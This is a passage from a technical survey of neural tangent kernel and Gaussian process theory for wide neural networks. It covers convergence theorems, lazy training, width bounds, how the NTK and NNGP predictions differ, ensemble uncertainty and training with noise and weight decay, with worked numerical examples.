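This linearised network is linear in its parameters but usually not in its input, because the gradient ∇f₀(x) is a complicated function of x. Training it on squared error is linear regression with the initial gradients as features. Its kernel is Θ̂₀ at every moment, so the equation for the outputs has an exact solution:

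f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ̂₀(x, X) Θ̂₀(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηtΘ̂₀(X, X))) (y − f₀(X)).

At infinite width, Θ replaces Θ̂₀, and the formula becomes the one for training only the last layer, with Θ in place of K. The mean prediction after long training is therefore Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹y. But the untrained function f₀ still has covariance K, so the spread of predictions across seeds depends on both kernels.

On the training inputs themselves, the solution reduces to

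y − f_t(X) = exp(−ηtΘ(X, X)) (y − f₀(X)).

Each eigenvector of the kernel matrix is a pattern of errors that shrinks independently of the others, by a factor exp(−ηλt), where λ is its eigenvalue. In the two-point example, the matrix has rows (4, 0.637) and (0.637, 4). One eigenvector has equal errors at both inputs, with eigenvalue 4 + 0.637 = 4.64. The other has errors of equal size but opposite sign at the two inputs, with eigenvalue 4 − 0.637 = 3.36. With η = 1, the errors decay as follows.

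| Error pattern | All layers: rate | All layers: left at t = 1 | Last layer only: rate | Last layer only: left at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign at both inputs | 4.64 | 1.0% | 2.64 | 7.2% |
| Opposite signs | 3.36 | 3.5% | 1.36 | 25.6% |

For example, suppose the targets are 1 and 0 and the network starts with zero output at both inputs. The initial error (1, 0) is an equal mix of the two patterns. At t = 0.25 the outputs are about 0.63 and 0.06. The second output starts at its target, rises because the same-sign error shrinks faster, and then returns to 0.

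On real data the rates differ much more. Jacot and colleagues estimated the kernel for 512 MNIST digits with a network of width 10,000 and found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern, a nearly equal error on every image, therefore decays about 42 times as fast as the second. They suggest that this is a reason to stop training early, because the patterns with small eigenvalues tend to contain more of the noise.

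### The convergence theorem

The exact solution describes the linearised network, and it describes the original network only if the two stay close throughout training. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant over any fixed period of training as the layers go to infinite width one after another. In 2019, Lee and colleagues strengthened this result by widening all the layers together and covering all training times.

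Let λ_min and λ_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Θ(X, X), and define the critical learning rate as

η_critical = 2/(λ_min + λ_max).

Take any test input of norm at most 1, and any learning rate below η_critical. With probability arbitrarily close to 1 over the random initialisation, the largest gap between the outputs of the network and its linearised version at any time in training is at most a constant times 1/√n. The change in the tangent kernel has a bound of the same order. The theorem has several conditions:

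- The dataset stays fixed as the width grows, and no two training inputs are identical.
- The smallest eigenvalue λ_min is positive.
- Training uses squared error and computes every gradient on the full dataset.
- The hidden layers have equal widths, or widths in fixed proportions.
- The slope of the nonlinearity is bounded and changes continuously, at a bounded rate. This includes the hyperbolic tangent but not ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1.

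A single discrete step multiplies the error pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, which determines the critical learning rate. In the two-point example, η_critical = 2/(4.64 + 3.36) = 0.25, and a step of that size multiplies the two patterns by −0.16 and 0.16. With smaller steps, the pattern with the smallest eigenvalue always shrinks slowest, and the proof uses this to bound the total error. The linearised network diverges only above 2/λ_max, which is 0.43 here. On most real datasets λ_max is far larger than λ_min, so the two thresholds nearly coincide. These values are for the NTK parameterisation. In the standard parameterisation, the theorem holds if the learning rate is also divided by the width. Larger steps can take a finite network away from its linearised version.

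The proof has to avoid a circular argument. The parameters stay near their starting point only if the error falls quickly, the error falls quickly only if the kernel's eigenvalues change little, and the eigenvalues change little only if the parameters stay near their starting point. Lee and colleagues avoid the circularity by induction over the training steps. As long as the kernel has changed little, each step shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor, so the distances the parameters move are bounded by a geometric series. In a wide enough network, the sum of that series is too small to change the kernel much, so the next step shrinks the error too. A standard inequality for differential equations then turns the bound on the kernel into a bound on the outputs.

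The condition on λ_min is usually easy to meet. Jacot and colleagues showed that it holds for distinct inputs of equal length if the network has at least one hidden layer and the nonlinearity is not a polynomial. It can fail when one input is a multiple of another. For example, the output of a ReLU network without biases at 2x is always twice its output at x, so the network cannot fit unrelated targets at both inputs.

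Fixing the dataset is a stronger restriction, because the constants in the theorem depend on the number of examples. When Lee and colleagues increased the training set from 32 to 4,096 examples, the gap between the networks and their linearised versions grew, and widening the networks reduced it again. So a width that is large enough for a hundred images may be too small for 50,000.

With cross-entropy loss, some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target. Lee and colleagues found that the network and its linearised version could then differ greatly late in training, especially at small widths.

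### Lazy training

Large width is only one way to obtain a nearly constant kernel. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy whenever the paths of the model and its linearised version, which always agree at the beginning, stay nearly the same until training stops.

A model with a single parameter w can show lazy training. Let f = α(w² − 1), with w = 1 at the start and a target of 1. The initial output is 0, and training must bring w² to 1 + 1/α. The tangent kernel is the squared derivative, 4α²w², so it grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α. With α = 1, w moves from 1 to 1.41 and the kernel doubles. With α = 100, w moves only to 1.005 and the kernel grows by 1%, because at a large output scale a tiny change in w is enough to fit the target.

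Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion for squared error. Training is lazy when

κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the first derivatives)²

is much smaller than 1. In the one-parameter model, κ = 1/(2α). Three changes can make κ small:

- Multiplying the output by a large α has this effect on essentially any smooth model whose initial output is close to zero. Over a fixed training time, the gap between the model and its linearised version shrinks in proportion to 1/α.
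- Larger initial weights do the same in a ReLU network without biases, provided the initial output stays bounded. Doubling every weight in a network with q layers of weights multiplies the output by 2^q.
- Greater width makes a network with one hidden layer lazy if the sum over its hidden units has the usual factor 1/√n in front. With a factor of 1/n instead, the kernel keeps changing even at infinite width.

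Chizat and colleagues compared the factors 1/√n and 1/n on a task where the targets came from a small network with three hidden units and 100-dimensional inputs. As they widened the trained network, its test error became high with 1/√n but stayed close to zero with 1/n. Freezing therefore results from width combined with a particular scaling, and it made the network worse on this task.

Liu and colleagues argue that rescaling the output does not explain the original NTK result. Multiplying the output by α is equivalent to dividing the targets by α, which makes the initial error small relative to the scale of the model. In an ordinary wide network, the initial error is not small, but κ is still small because the second derivatives vanish. The two accounts are mathematically compatible, since both mechanisms reduce κ. The difference matters in practice because a narrow network with a large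 output scale can be lazy, while a wide network with a nonlinear output may not be.

### How wide is wide enough?

A bound proportional to 1/√n gives no usable width until someone works out the constant. In the proof by Lee and colleagues, the required width grows at least as fast as 1/λ_min⁴, so halving the smallest eigenvalue multiplies the width by 16. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, give an explicit formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With probability 1 − δ, gradient flow brings the training error to zero if the width is at least of order

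m⁶ / (λ_min⁴ δ³),

where m is the number of examples and λ_min belongs to the kernel for the hidden weights alone. For 1,000 examples, m⁶ is already 10¹⁸.

Arora and colleagues proved that a wide enough trained ReLU network of any depth, with its output scaled down so that it starts near zero, gives almost the same prediction at a test input as kernel regression with Θ. They show only that the required width is some polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and 1/λ_min. For L hidden layers, their bound requires a width of order L¹⁴/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor, just to bring the empirical kernel within ε of Θ before training. With three hidden layers and ε = 0.1, L¹⁴/ε⁴ is about 5 × 10¹⁰.

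*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most precise figures. Zhu wrote out the convergence argument in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step by computer. The theorem covers hyperbolic tangent networks with one hidden layer and fixed biases. The hidden units come in pairs with output weights +1 and −1, so the initial output is exactly zero. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability the squared training error decays at least as fast as exp(−λ_min t/2).

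Zhu evaluated the required width for random inputs, with a failure probability of 1%. For 16 training inputs, the theorem needs between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ hidden units, and for 32 it needs between 1.0 × 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶. The proof needs almost all of this width to keep the kernel from drifting during training. It needs only a few hundred million units to bring the initial kernel close to its limit. Zhu describes the widths the theorem requires as far beyond practical ones.

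The formal proof also supports Liu and colleagues on how to measure the change in the parameters. If one uses the largest change in any single weight, the bound on the second derivatives grows like √n, and this argument for approximating the network by its linearisation fails. With Euclidean distance, the gap between the network and its linearisation shrinks like 1/√n. Zhu checked the Euclidean bound in Lean under additional assumptions, but has not yet connected it to the main theorem.

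Such widths are sufficient for the proofs, but much smaller ones may be enough in practice. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, showed that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can reach a low test misclassification rate at a much smaller width, which grows only like a power of the logarithm of the number of examples. Their analysis depends on how well the limiting kernel separates the classes. Their goal was correct classification, which requires only the right sign of the output and is easier than fitting every target exactly.

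Measured kernels also change much less than the proofs allow. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, at a range of widths n. The relative change in the tangent kernel fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. The theorem guarantees only 1/√n, and it does not cover ReLU. On a small two-dimensional task, Jacot and colleagues found that after 200 steps the kernel had grown visibly in networks of width 500 but had barely changed at width 10,000.

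The small network with one hidden layer suggests why the change is of order 1/n. Each hidden weight moves in proportion to its output weight aᵢ, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The resulting changes in the kernel's n terms are each of order 1/√n, but they mostly cancel, so their average is of order 1/n.

For deeper networks, Huang and Yau (2019) derived an infinite chain of equations in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*. The tangent kernel changes at a rate set by a higher-order kernel, which itself changes at a rate set by the next, and so on. Golikov and colleagues obtain the 1/n rate from a similar chain. They rely on a rule for how such quantities scale with width, which Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) conjectured in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* and which has been proved only in certain cases.

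At initialisation, the empirical kernel of a finite network of width n differs randomly from Θ by an amount of order 1/√n. Training changes the kernel by an amount of order 1/n, which is smaller than this initial difference when the network is wide. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that a network's own kernel, measured before training, predicted its later outputs better than the infinite-width kernel Θ did.

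## How the two predictions differ on the same data

Exact Bayesian inference on an infinitely wide network gives the NNGP posterior, while training every layer of the same network by gradient descent gives the NTK-GP. Given the same examples without noise, both are Gaussian distributions over functions that pass through every target. At other inputs, their means and covariances can both differ.

### Means and covariances

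Both means are weighted sums of the targets. For a test input x, let

r_K(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ and r_Θ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

Each is a row with one number per training example. After long training, the two distributions are as follows, where ᵀ turns a row into a column.

| | NNGP posterior | NTK-GP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at x | r_K(x) y | r_Θ(x) y |
| Covariance between x and x′ | K(x, x′) − r_K(x) K(X, x′) | K(x, x′) − r_Θ(x) K(X, x′) − K(x, X) r_Θ(x′)ᵀ + r_Θ(x) K(X, X) r_Θ(x′)ᵀ |

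Lee and colleagues derived the NTK-GP formulas in 2019. Its covariance contains both kernels because a trained network is the sum of a random starting function and a correction:

f(x) = f₀(x) + r_Θ(x) (y − f₀(X)).

The kernel Θ determines the correction, but the spread across seeds comes from f₀, which has covariance K.

The part of f(x) that varies between seeds is f₀(x) − r_Θ(x) f₀(X). The four terms of the covariance come from multiplying this expression by its counterpart at x′. The first term is the covariance of the starting functions at the test inputs. The last term is the variation the correction carries over from the training inputs. The two middle terms account for the correlation between the starting function's values at test and training inputs. If r_K replaces r_Θ, the last term cancels one of the middle terms, leaving the NNGP covariance.

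### Why gradient descent leaves more variance

To compare the two covariances, split the random part of the trained network in two:

f₀(x) − r_Θ(x) f₀(X) = [f₀(x) − r_K(x) f₀(X)] + (r_K(x) − r_Θ(x)) f₀(X).

The bracket is the error of the best possible prediction of f₀(x) from the starting function's values at the training inputs. For a Gaussian process, this error is independent of those values, so the covariances of the two parts add up:

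NTK-GP covariance = NNGP posterior covariance + (r_Θ(x) − r_K(x)) K(X, X) (r_Θ(x′) − r_K(x′))ᵀ.

When x = x′, the added term is the variance of a random variable, so it can't be negative. The weights r_K are the best ones for cancelling the random starting function at a test input. Gradient descent on all layers uses r_Θ instead, so it generally cancels less of that function.

Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, derive the covariance in this form from a theory of noisy training that covers both kernels. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, had already proved that the NTK-GP covariance is at least as large, and extended the result to noisy targets.

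The comparison assumes that the Bayesian prior has the same weight variance as the random initialisation. With a broader prior, the order can reverse. In the ReLU network of the two-point example, doubling the prior variance of every weight multiplies both K and the NNGP posterior variance by four.

### Predictions in the two-point example

In the two-point example, let the targets be +1 at 0 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees. For two inputs separated by an angle θ, the kernels are

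K = (2/π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

Θ = (2/π)(sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ).

At a test input of 30 degrees, the angles to the two training inputs are 30 and 60 degrees. This gives K(x, X) = (1.762, 1.218) and Θ(x, X) = (3.205, 1.885). The targets are equal and opposite, so multiplying y by the inverse of the kernel matrix just divides it by the difference between the matrix's diagonal and off-diagonal entries. The means are

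NNGP: (1.762 − 1.218)/(2 − 0.637) = 0.399,

NTK-GP: (3.205 − 1.885)/(4 − 0.637) = 0.393.

At 180 degrees, K(x, X) and Θ(x, X) are both (0, 0.637), and the means are −0.637/1.363 = −0.467 and −0.637/3.363 = −0.189.

| Test input | Distribution | Weight on the target at 0° | Weight on the target at 90° | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | NNGP | 0.764 | 0.366 | 0.399 | 0.208 |
| 30° | NTK-GP | 0.745 | 0.353 | 0.393 | 0.209 |
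| 180° | NNGP | −0.113 | 0.354 | −0.467 | 1.77 |
| 180° | NTK-GP | −0.026 | 0.163 | −0.189 | 1.84 |

The means differ at 180 degrees because, in this network, the hidden layer's contribution to Θ is proportional to the inner product of the two inputs, so it is zero for inputs at right angles. Training the hidden layer therefore helps the network fit the target at 90 degrees without directly changing the output at 180 degrees. A small step that raises the output at 90 degrees raises the output at 180 degrees by 0.637/2 = 0.32 times as much if only the last layer learns, but by 0.637/4 = 0.16 times as much if both layers learn. The example at 0 degrees has no direct effect on the output at 180 degrees in either case, because a ReLU unit without a bias is never active for both an input and its opposite.

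The two predictions are close at 30 degrees partly because two effects nearly cancel. Relative to its value at zero angle, Θ falls faster than K as the angle grows, which weakens each training example's influence on the test input. But the two examples also interfere less with each other, so fitting both takes less correction. The predictions also cannot differ much in this region because both means must equal +1 at 0 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees, and by symmetry both are 0 at 45 degrees.

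The two predictions differ much less in variance than in mean. Even at 180 degrees, the extra term is only 0.07, because most of the variance there comes from the part of the starting function that neither set of weights can cancel. Two ensembles could therefore have nearly the same variance but clearly different average predictions.

### When the two distributions coincide

Multiplying a kernel by a constant does not change its weights r, so the two distributions are the same when the tangent kernel Θ is a multiple of the Gaussian process kernel K. This is the case when gradient descent trains only the last layer, because Θ then equals K.

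The other case is a linear network without biases, in which φ(z) = z. The slope φ′ is always 1, so the recursions become

K_next = σ_w² K_prev and Θ_next = K_next + σ_w² Θ_prev.

Each layer of weights adds one copy of K to Θ, so a network with q layers of weights has Θ = qK. Lee and colleagues mention this case as a possible exception to their claim that gradient descent does not sample a posterior. Biases break this proportionality because an output bias adds σ_b² to both kernels, while the weights contribute q times as much to Θ as to K.

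The two predictions can also differ when the targets are noisy, even if they nearly match on noise-free data. The formulas then add the noise variance to the diagonal of each kernel matrix, so the scale of the kernel affects the mean. In a linear network with q layers of weights, the mean from Θ with noise variance σ² equals the mean from K with noise variance σ²/q. In the ReLU example, a noise variance of 1 changes the mean at 30 degrees from 0.399 to 0.230 for K and from 0.393 to 0.303 for Θ.

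### Why the NTK-GP is not a Bayesian posterior

Lee and colleagues state that, outside such special cases, the NTK-GP is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. The reason is that a Bayesian model uses the same prior for every dataset. With no training examples, the networks remain at their starting functions, so the prior would have to be the Gaussian process with covariance K. The trained networks fit their targets exactly, so the observations would have to be noiseless. But conditioning that prior on noiseless observations gives the NNGP posterior, which differs from the NTK-GP.

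One could still construct a prior that reproduces the NTK-GP for a particular set of training inputs. That prior would have to change with the inputs, so it could not represent beliefs held before seeing the inputs.

Using Θ as the prior covariance gives the right mean but the wrong covariance. In the two-point example, the prior variance would be 4 at every input, while the starting functions have variance 2. Halving Θ corrects the prior variance without changing the mean, but the variance after training is still wrong. With a single training example at 0 degrees, the halved prior gives a posterior variance of 1.95 at 90 degrees, while the trained networks have a variance of 1.85.

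### An ensemble of 100 networks

Lee and colleagues tested which distribution wide networks follow by training 100 of them from different random initializations. Each network had three hidden layers of 8,192 units, tanh activations and no biases. Every gradient step used all 128 training examples.

They then blended two training inputs from different classes in varying proportions and recorded the mean and spread of the 100 outputs for each blend. The mean and spread both followed the NTK-GP formulas throughout training. The NNGP prediction was similar to the distribution of outputs at the end of training, but "noticeably" different.

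The experiment used layers 64 times as wide as the number of examples, which favours the theory. The test inputs lay between two training points, where the targets constrain both distributions and the gap between them may be smaller than elsewhere. The networks followed the NTK-GP more closely, but the comparison was visual and did not measure by how much.

### Adding the missing variance

Practitioners often estimate uncertainty from the spread of predictions across a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained from different seeds. At infinite width, the ensemble's members are draws from the NTK-GP, so their spread is not a posterior uncertainty. Bobby He and colleagues modify the networks so that the spread becomes a posterior uncertainty, with Θ as the prior covariance.

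As in last-layer training, the covariance of the starting functions must match the kernel that governs training, which is now Θ instead of K. The missing part is Θ − K, the contribution of the earlier layers. He and colleagues supply it with a random function δ(x), which they add to each network's output and never train:

1. Draw the network's initial parameters θ₀ as usual.
2. Draw a second, independent set of parameters and set those of the last layer to zero. Call the result θ*.
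3. Define δ(x) = ∇f(x) · θ*, using the gradient of the original network at θ₀.
4. Train f(x) + δ(x) on the targets, adjusting only the parameters of f.

At infinite width, δ has covariance Θ − K and is independent of f₀, so the modified network starts with covariance K + (Θ − K) = Θ. Since δ does not depend on the parameters being adjusted, the gradients and the tangent kernel stay the same. In the NTK parameterisation, each trained network is then an exact sample from a Gaussian process posterior with mean r_Θ(x) y and covariance

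Θ(x, x′) − r_Θ(x) Θ(X, x′).

This posterior has the same mean as an ordinary ensemble, but its covariance is at least as large. In the two-point example, its variance is 0.95 rather than 0.21 at 30 degrees, and 3.90 rather than 1.84 at 180 degrees. He and colleagues call it the "NTKGP", although others had already used "NTK-GP" for the distribution of ordinary trained networks.

To handle noisy targets, they add fresh noise to the targets and penalise parameters for moving from their starting values, as in last-layer training, but in every layer. An earlier method, randomised priors, used the same noise and penalty without δ, and its covariance at infinite width still depends on both kernels.

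He and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on a one-dimensional regression task with 20 training points in two clusters. Ordinary ensembles and randomised priors had roughly the right mean, but only the modified ensemble matched the variance of the exact posterior. The others were overconfident away from the data.

A valid posterior may not give better predictions, because its prior may suit the task badly. On flight delays, the modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones when the test data resembled the training data, but did better on flights from later in the year. He et al. also trained ensembles on MNIST digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and NotMNIST, a set of letter images, counting every prediction on a letter as an error. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensembles had an error rate more than 15% lower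 than the alternatives. Their error on the digits alone was about 0.2% higher. The modified ensembles had no clear advantage in a similar test with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown photographs of house numbers.

The size of δ relative to the targets also matters, because training cannot change it. He et al. had to tune this scale for classification, and found that adjusting it could make predictions more accurate on familiar data but less cautious on unfamiliar data, or the reverse.

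### Observation noise and a chosen starting function

The penalty on distance from the starting parameters was already in use, but earlier analyses had assumed that wide networks trained with it stay close to their linearised versions. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, proved it. They consider the loss

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ½ β‖θ − θ₀‖²,

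where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the NTK parameterisation, the linearised network converges to

f₀(x) + Θ̂₀(x, X) (Θ̂₀(X, X) + βI)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

The penalty strength β appears in the same place as the noise variance in Gaussian process regression. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, does not have this form.

Earlier arguments relied on the training error shrinking to zero, but the penalty stops the network from fitting the targets exactly. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues instead showed that the gradient of the whole penalised loss shrinks exponentially, which limits how far the parameters can move. The gap between the network and its linearised version is of order 1/√n, up to a power of log n. When β is above zero, the proof no longer requires the smallest eigenvalue of Θ(X, X) to be positive.

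By this result, the average prediction across random seeds is the Bayesian posterior mean for noisy targets with Θ as the prior covariance. The covariance of the predictions is not the matching posterior covariance, because the spread across seeds still comes from starting functions with covariance K.

Their second result removes that spread. They subtract the network's starting function and add any chosen function m, so the shifted network is

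f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀) + m(x).

It starts exactly at m, and its gradients are unchanged. After training at infinite width, its output is

m(x) + Θ(x, X) (Θ(X, X) + βI)⁻¹ (y − m(X)),

which is the posterior mean for a prior with mean m and covariance Θ. It no longer depends on the random seed, so one trained network replaces both the ensemble and the inversion of a large kernel matrix. The user has to store the initial parameters and evaluate the initial network as well, and gets no estimate of uncertainty.

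Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues warn that starting with zero output weights does not have the same effect. The likely reason, based on the recursion for Θ, is that the gradients with respect to the hidden weights contain the output weights as factors, so they vanish at the start and the initial tangent kernel is K instead of Θ.

In experiments on synthetic data and three standard regression datasets, the gap between trained networks and kernel regression shrank as width increased. Using a network trained on one synthetic task as the prior mean for a related task reduced the test error compared with training from scratch, mostly when the second task had 20 or fewer examples.

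*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to cross-entropy loss. The same penalty stops the outputs from growing without limit and keeps a wide network close to its linearised version. Each trained network then gives the most probable function given the training data, under a prior with covariance Θ centred on that network's own starting function.

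Plenk and colleagues compared the spread of these networks with a posterior, which they approximated by a Gaussian centered on its most probable function (the Laplace approximation). By their approximate formulas, the ensemble has a smaller covariance than this posterior, even if its starting functions have covariance Θ. An ensemble trained with squared error also has too small a covariance when every network learns from identical targets. He and colleagues' method adds fresh noise to each network's targets, which supplies exactly the missing variance.

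## Which kernel applies at which stage of training

The NNGP describes a wide network before training, and the NTK describes it during noise-free gradient descent, although the NNGP kernel K also determines how the trained networks spread around their mean. When training includes noise and weight decay, the network first moves to the NTK solution, but with enough further training it drifts away and ends at the NNGP posterior. The common summary that the NNGP applies before training and the NTK during training omits this last stage. Huang and Deng present the kernels in much this way, with the NTK as an account of learning dynamics built on the NNGP.

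### Gradient descent with noise and weight decay

Avidan and colleagues calculate this whole path for fully connected networks of infinite width. The initial weights are independent Gaussians with variance σ₀². The cost is

E(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (T/2σ_p²) ‖θ‖²,

and the parameters follow

dθ/dt = −∇E(θ) + ξ(t).

Here ξ is white noise, which gives each parameter independent random pushes whose total variance grows at a rate of 2T. Physicists call this process Langevin dynamics and T the temperature.

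The weight decay contains a factor of T so that training ends at a Bayesian posterior. Langevin dynamics settles into an equilibrium in which the probability of θ is proportional to exp(−E(θ)/T). With this cost, that equals

exp(−Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²/2T) × exp(−‖θ‖²/2σ_p²).

The first factor is the likelihood of the targets when the observation noise has variance T. The second is a Gaussian prior on the weights with variance σ_p², which need not equal the initial variance σ₀². Cohen, Malka and Ringel (2020) make the same point in *Learning curves for deep neural networks*: the relevant prior is the distribution of functions that the network would reach if it trained on no data, so it depends on the training settings, not the initialisation.

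Without data, each weight performs a random walk with a pull towards zero. Its variance at time t is

σ_p² + (σ₀² − σ_p²) exp(−2Tt/σ_p²),

and its covariance with its own initial value fades in proportion to exp(−Tt/σ_p²). Noise and decay therefore replace the initial weights with fresh ones over a time of order σ_p²/T.

### The neural dynamical kernel

In noise-free training of an infinitely wide network, a correction to the weights affects the outputs permanently. With noise and weight decay, the effect wears off, because decay shrinks the correction and the other weights drift away from the values they had when it was made. Avidan and colleagues therefore define a kernel that depends on two times, the neural dynamical kernel. For t ≥ t′ it is

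D(t, t′; x, x′) = exp(−T(t − t′)/σ_p²) E[∇f_t(x) · ∇f_t′(x′)].

The expectation is over weights that drift under noise and decay alone. The data can be left out because, at infinite width, learning changes each weight by a vanishing amount. D measures how much a correction for input x′ at time t′ still affects the output at x at time t. The mean prediction is the sum of all past corrections:

mean_t(x) = ∫₀ᵗ D(t, t′; x, X) (y − mean_t′(X)) dt′.

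At t = t′ = 0, D equals Θ by definition. Its connection to K appears only after a long time:

T ∫₀ᵗ D(t, t′; x, x′) dt′ → K(x, x′),

where K is the NNGP kernel for the prior variance σ_p².

To see why, consider a network that has drifted without data until its weight variance has settled. Let C be the covariance between its output at x at time t and its output at x′ at an earlier time t′. Avidan and colleagues show that D equals 1/T times the rate at which C grows with t′. This is a case of the fluctuation–dissipation theorem from physics, which relates a system's spontaneous fluctuations to its response to a push. C is zero when t′ is far in the past, because noise has since replaced the output weights, and it equals K when t′ = t. The integral of D over t′ is therefore K/T.

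This result gives the final prediction. Suppose the errors on the training inputs have settled at constant values e. Then the mean prediction is K(x, X)e/T, and on the training inputs themselves y − e = K(X, X)e/T. Solving for e gives

e = T (K(X, X) + TI)⁻¹ y,

mean(x) = K(x, X) (K(X, X) + TI)⁻¹ y,

which is the NNGP posterior mean with noise variance T. The remaining errors are only of order T, but each correction lasts for a time of order 1/T, so together they sustain outputs of order 1.

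### Two phases

When T is small, training has two distinct phases. The first is driven by the gradient and takes a time of order 1. Noise and decay have little effect during this time, so D stays equal to Θ and the integral equation reduces to the ordinary NTK equation, whose solution approaches the NTK-GP mean.

By then the loss has fallen to order T, and its gradient is no stronger than the noise and the decay. In the diffusive phase that follows, the weights move randomly among solutions that fit the data. This phase lasts for a time of order σ_p²/T and ends at the NNGP posterior.

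In the two-point example, the targets are +1 at 0 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees, and we set the initial and prior variances both to 2. Avidan and colleagues put the scale factor σ_w in the weights instead of in front of them, which halves Θ here but leaves the predictions unchanged. With their convention, the training error decays exponentially at a rate of 1.68, so less than 1% remains after three units of time. With T = 0.001, the diffusive phase has a time constant σ_p²/T of 2,000 units.

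| At 180 degrees | Before training | After the gradient-driven phase | After the diffusive phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | −0.189 | −0.467 |
| Variance | 2 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| Correlation with the starting output | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Kernel that determines the mean | none | Θ | K |
| Kernels that determine the variance | K | K and Θ | K |

In a numerical solution of the integral equation for small T, the mean moves between the last two columns, reaching about −0.42 after half a time constant and −0.45 after one. Throughout this time, the mean outputs at the two training inputs stay within order T of their targets, so one cannot tell from the training error that the prediction elsewhere has more than doubled.

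The correlations show that, after noise-free gradient descent, the output at 180 degrees still depends almost entirely on the network's initial random function. The diffusive phase removes that dependence, although networks still differ because each was trained with different noise.

In a linear network, Θ is a multiple of K, so the mean stays constant during the diffusive phase. The variance still changes if the two weight variances, σ_p² and σ₀², differ. With q layers of weights, the variance at the end of the diffusive phase is (σ_p²/σ₀²)^q times its value at the end of the gradient-driven phase.

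The network keeps fitting its targets during the diffusive phase because small gradients continually realign the output weights with the drifting hidden weights. Avidan and colleagues calculated what happens when the output weights are frozen while the hidden weights keep drifting. For MNIST fours and nines, accuracy on the training images eventually falls to chance. For zeros and ones, it stays at about 90%, because images of the two digits differ in norm, and the outputs of ReLU units still reflect this difference after their weights have changed completely.

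### Accuracy during the diffusive phase

Avidan and colleagues solved their equations for a network with one hidden layer, in the limit where T goes to zero. The task was to classify CIFAR-10 images as aeroplanes or frogs, with 1,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The accuracies are for the mean prediction, which corresponds to a very large ensemble.

With the error function as the nonlinearity, a smooth S-shaped curve like the hyperbolic tangent, the result depended strongly on the two variances:

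- With a small initial variance and a large prior variance, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points during the diffusive phase.
- With a large initial variance and a small prior variance, it fell by about 12 points.

The error function is almost linear near zero. Small weights keep the units' inputs in that range, so the network behaves much like a linear model and classifies these images poorly. Large weights make the units act more like step functions. The initial variance determines Θ and the prior variance determines the final K, so the phase with the larger variance gives the better classifier. The 10-point gain therefore does not reflect a general advantage of the NNGP over the NTK.

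For ReLU, changing the weight variance only rescales each kernel, so the diffusive phase has the same start and end points whatever the initial and prior variances are. The variances do affect the path between those points. Performance moved steadily from one to the other when the initial variance was large and the prior variance was small, but changed direction when the initial variance was small and the prior variance was large. A network stopped partway through the diffusive phase may therefore perform better or worse than both kernels.

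These results come from solving the infinite-width equations, and there is less evidence from trained networks. Avidan and colleagues trained 100 networks with 10,000 hidden units on 400 images of aeroplanes and frogs, with T = 0.0001, an initial standard deviation of 0.2 and a prior standard deviation of 1. The runs took 300,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, which is three time constants. The test loss dropped quickly at first. During a long second phase, it fluctuated while the training loss stayed low and the weights slowly spread to their new standard deviation.

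They also compared the theory with the average of 5,000 networks of width 1,000, trained on ten MNIST digits, and found "remarkable agreement". The comparison used predictions for a single test image. It supports the equations but does not show how well they hold for large datasets.

### The order of the limits

The result of long training with little noise depends on which limit is taken first, because the influence of the initial weights decays as exp(−Tt/σ_p²). If T goes to zero first, this factor stays 1 however long training continues, which gives the NTK solution. If t goes to infinity first at a fixed positive T, the factor goes to 0 and stays there when T is then reduced, which gives the NNGP posterior.

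Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, add a fourth quantity to width, time and noise. They divide the output of a network of width n by an additional factor γ₀√n, where γ₀ is the feature-learning strength. With γ₀ fixed, this gives the factor 1/n, with which the kernel keeps changing even at infinite width. As γ₀ goes to zero, training becomes lazy. They obtain four kernels by taking limits in different orders:

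| Kernel | First limit | Second limit | Third limit | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP | time → ∞ | width → ∞ | γ₀ → 0 | noise |
| NTK | noise → 0 | width → ∞ | γ₀ → 0 | time |
| Adaptive Bayesian kernel | time → ∞ | width → ∞ | none | noise, γ₀ |
| Adaptive NTK | noise → 0 | width → ∞ | time → ∞ | γ₀ |

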